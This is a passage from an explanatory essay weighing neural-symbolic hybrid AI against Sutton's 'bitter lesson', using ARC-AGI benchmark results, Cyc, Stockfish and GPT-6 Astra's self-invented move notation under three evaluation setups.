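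The combined system's accuracy is now 64 points below that of GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 below that of the 2026 contest winner. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks with open-source systems that run offline. He attributes the year's progress to both symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test, so the contest results do not clearly support either side of the argument over rules.

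### The case for hybrids

Belle and Marcus argue that some properties of logic are too basic to leave to a network's training. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl, and changing the names must not change the conclusion. A logical solver gets this right for any names, while a network learns it from examples and may fail on a case unlike them. Belle and Marcus conclude that a solver separate from the language model is unavoidable, and they cite studies from 2025 in which language models failed to carry out long procedures exactly.

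Their argument does not depend on neural networks staying weak, because a better network improves the perception half of a hybrid, and the rules still provide guarantees that a network can't, such as output that never breaks a stated constraint. They also say hybrids are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient, and admit that these systems can learn properties their designers did not intend.

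The experiments on longer questions support the claimed gains. The Concept Learner's score barely fell as programs grew longer, while the neural systems' scores fell by 4 to 7 points. But those were small networks from 2019 or earlier, and the claim that a separate solver is necessary looks weaker after 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several hidden rules and were expected to defeat neural networks. Twenty months earlier, in March 2025, ARC Prize had stated that pure language models scored 0% on the benchmark, and that its puzzles exposed gaps that do not close spontaneously through "scaling up" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

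Even a system that solves 95.8% of puzzles fails on about one in 24, and the score doesn't show which ones. Where a wrong answer is dangerous, the argument from constraints still holds, at least for the part of the task that someone can write down as rules.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument on the other side is Richard Sutton's essay "The bitter lesson" (2019). Sutton, who later won the Turing Award, argues that over seventy years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and general methods that used more computation for search and learning overtook these programs. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), he still holds this view and says that adding a "more manually crafted element" to today's systems is probably a mistake.

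Much of the evidence on neural-symbolic systems fits his pattern. On CLEVR, the hand-written executor gave a large advantage with a tenth of the images and almost none with all of them. On photographs, where nobody could write out the whole vocabulary, the Concept Learner only matched neural systems. Stein and colleagues found that as prompted models grow, they come closer to specially trained concept extractors and sometimes replace them, so training a specialized extractor brings less benefit.

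Berman's earlier system solved ARC puzzles by writing Python programs. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, he replaced the Python with plain English instructions, which a language model has to carry out. The new system writes 30 sets of instructions, then revises the best ones, making at most 40 attempts per puzzle. Giving up an exact programming language improved the result, probably because some rules are easier to describe than to program. The system still uses an exact comparison to test each attempt against the puzzle's examples.

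Sutton's argument applies less strongly to rules that define a task than to advice on how to do it. The rules of chess are complete and never change. Stockfish, the best chess program, combines a neural network with a search through the tree of allowed moves, as Scientific American points out. It would gain nothing by learning the legal moves from data. The definition of addition and Lean's proof rules also define their tasks. Rules about what makes a good chess move, or what a pedestrian looks like, are the sort of human insight that Sutton expects learning to overtake.

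The Cyc project, begun in 1984, tries to write down common sense and now holds more than 25 million statements, such as that people love their children. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who uses symbolic methods herself, calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea" because such statements have too many exceptions. She prefers to use whatever works in her robots and regards the dispute between the two camps as a distraction.

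Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has objected more broadly, calling neural-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Taken literally, this is wrong, since DeepProbLog and semantic loss both train a network through logical rules with ordinary gradients. The objection is fairer as a description of how hard such training is at scale, given how much computation exact training takes and how often it gets stuck.

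The rise from 0% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 is also weaker evidence for scaling than it seems, because the models changed in more than size. The 2026 models reason at length before answering, and developers train them differently from the language models that scored 0%. This is consistent with Sutton's position, since search and learning are both general methods. But the scores don't clearly support the narrower claim that making the same kind of network bigger is enough.

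### Who gets the credit when a model writes its own symbols?

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became a test case for both sides when it played ARC-AGI-3. This third edition of the puzzles is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of moves.

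*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI system builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he had urged for nearly a decade. Marcus adds that nobody knows how robust this ability is, which he regards as the key question. A defender of Sutton could reply that the model learned to invent the notation without anyone hand-crafting it, which is what general learning is supposed to achieve.

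ARC Prize ran the model in three setups, and they support different conclusions.

| Setup | What the model keeps or can use | Best score | Does separate software apply the symbols? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | notes that it chooses to keep | 62.7% | no |
| Provider adapter | its hidden reasoning from earlier turns | 99.9% | no |
| PRO-LONG | a sandbox where it can run code | – | yes |

In the first two setups, the network both writes the shorthand and works out what follows from it. No interpreter executes "extend8 to3", and ARC Prize describes the notation as less than a full programming language. These runs therefore do not meet the definition of a neural-symbolic system, which requires explicit rules or programs that reason over the symbols. They support Marcus's view that symbolic models of the world are useful, but they are evidence against the claim that a solver outside the network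 is necessary, at least for these games.

PRO-LONG qualifies as a neural-symbolic system. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. Python ran those programs exactly, so the interpreter contributed to the result. ARC Prize treats results from this setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Human players in its tests had no such tools.

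The gap between the first two setups also shows how much a comparison can depend on the way the baseline is run. With the same games and model, keeping the hidden reasoning raised the best score by 37 points and cut the cost of the best run from about $26,000 to $19,000. Comparing a hybrid with the 62.7% would lead to a very different conclusion than comparing it with the 99.9%. The games are also deterministic, with fixed goals, so neither figure shows how well such notes would work on a busy street.

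A researcher can measure how much a tool contributes by running the same model on the same tasks twice, with equal computation. In one run, an interpreter executes the programs the model writes, and in the other, the model works out their results itself. Any difference in accuracy is then due to the interpreter. In Logic-LM's comparison, which comes close to this design, the solver raised GPT-4's accuracy on law school puzzles but lowered it on PrOntoQA's simple deductions.
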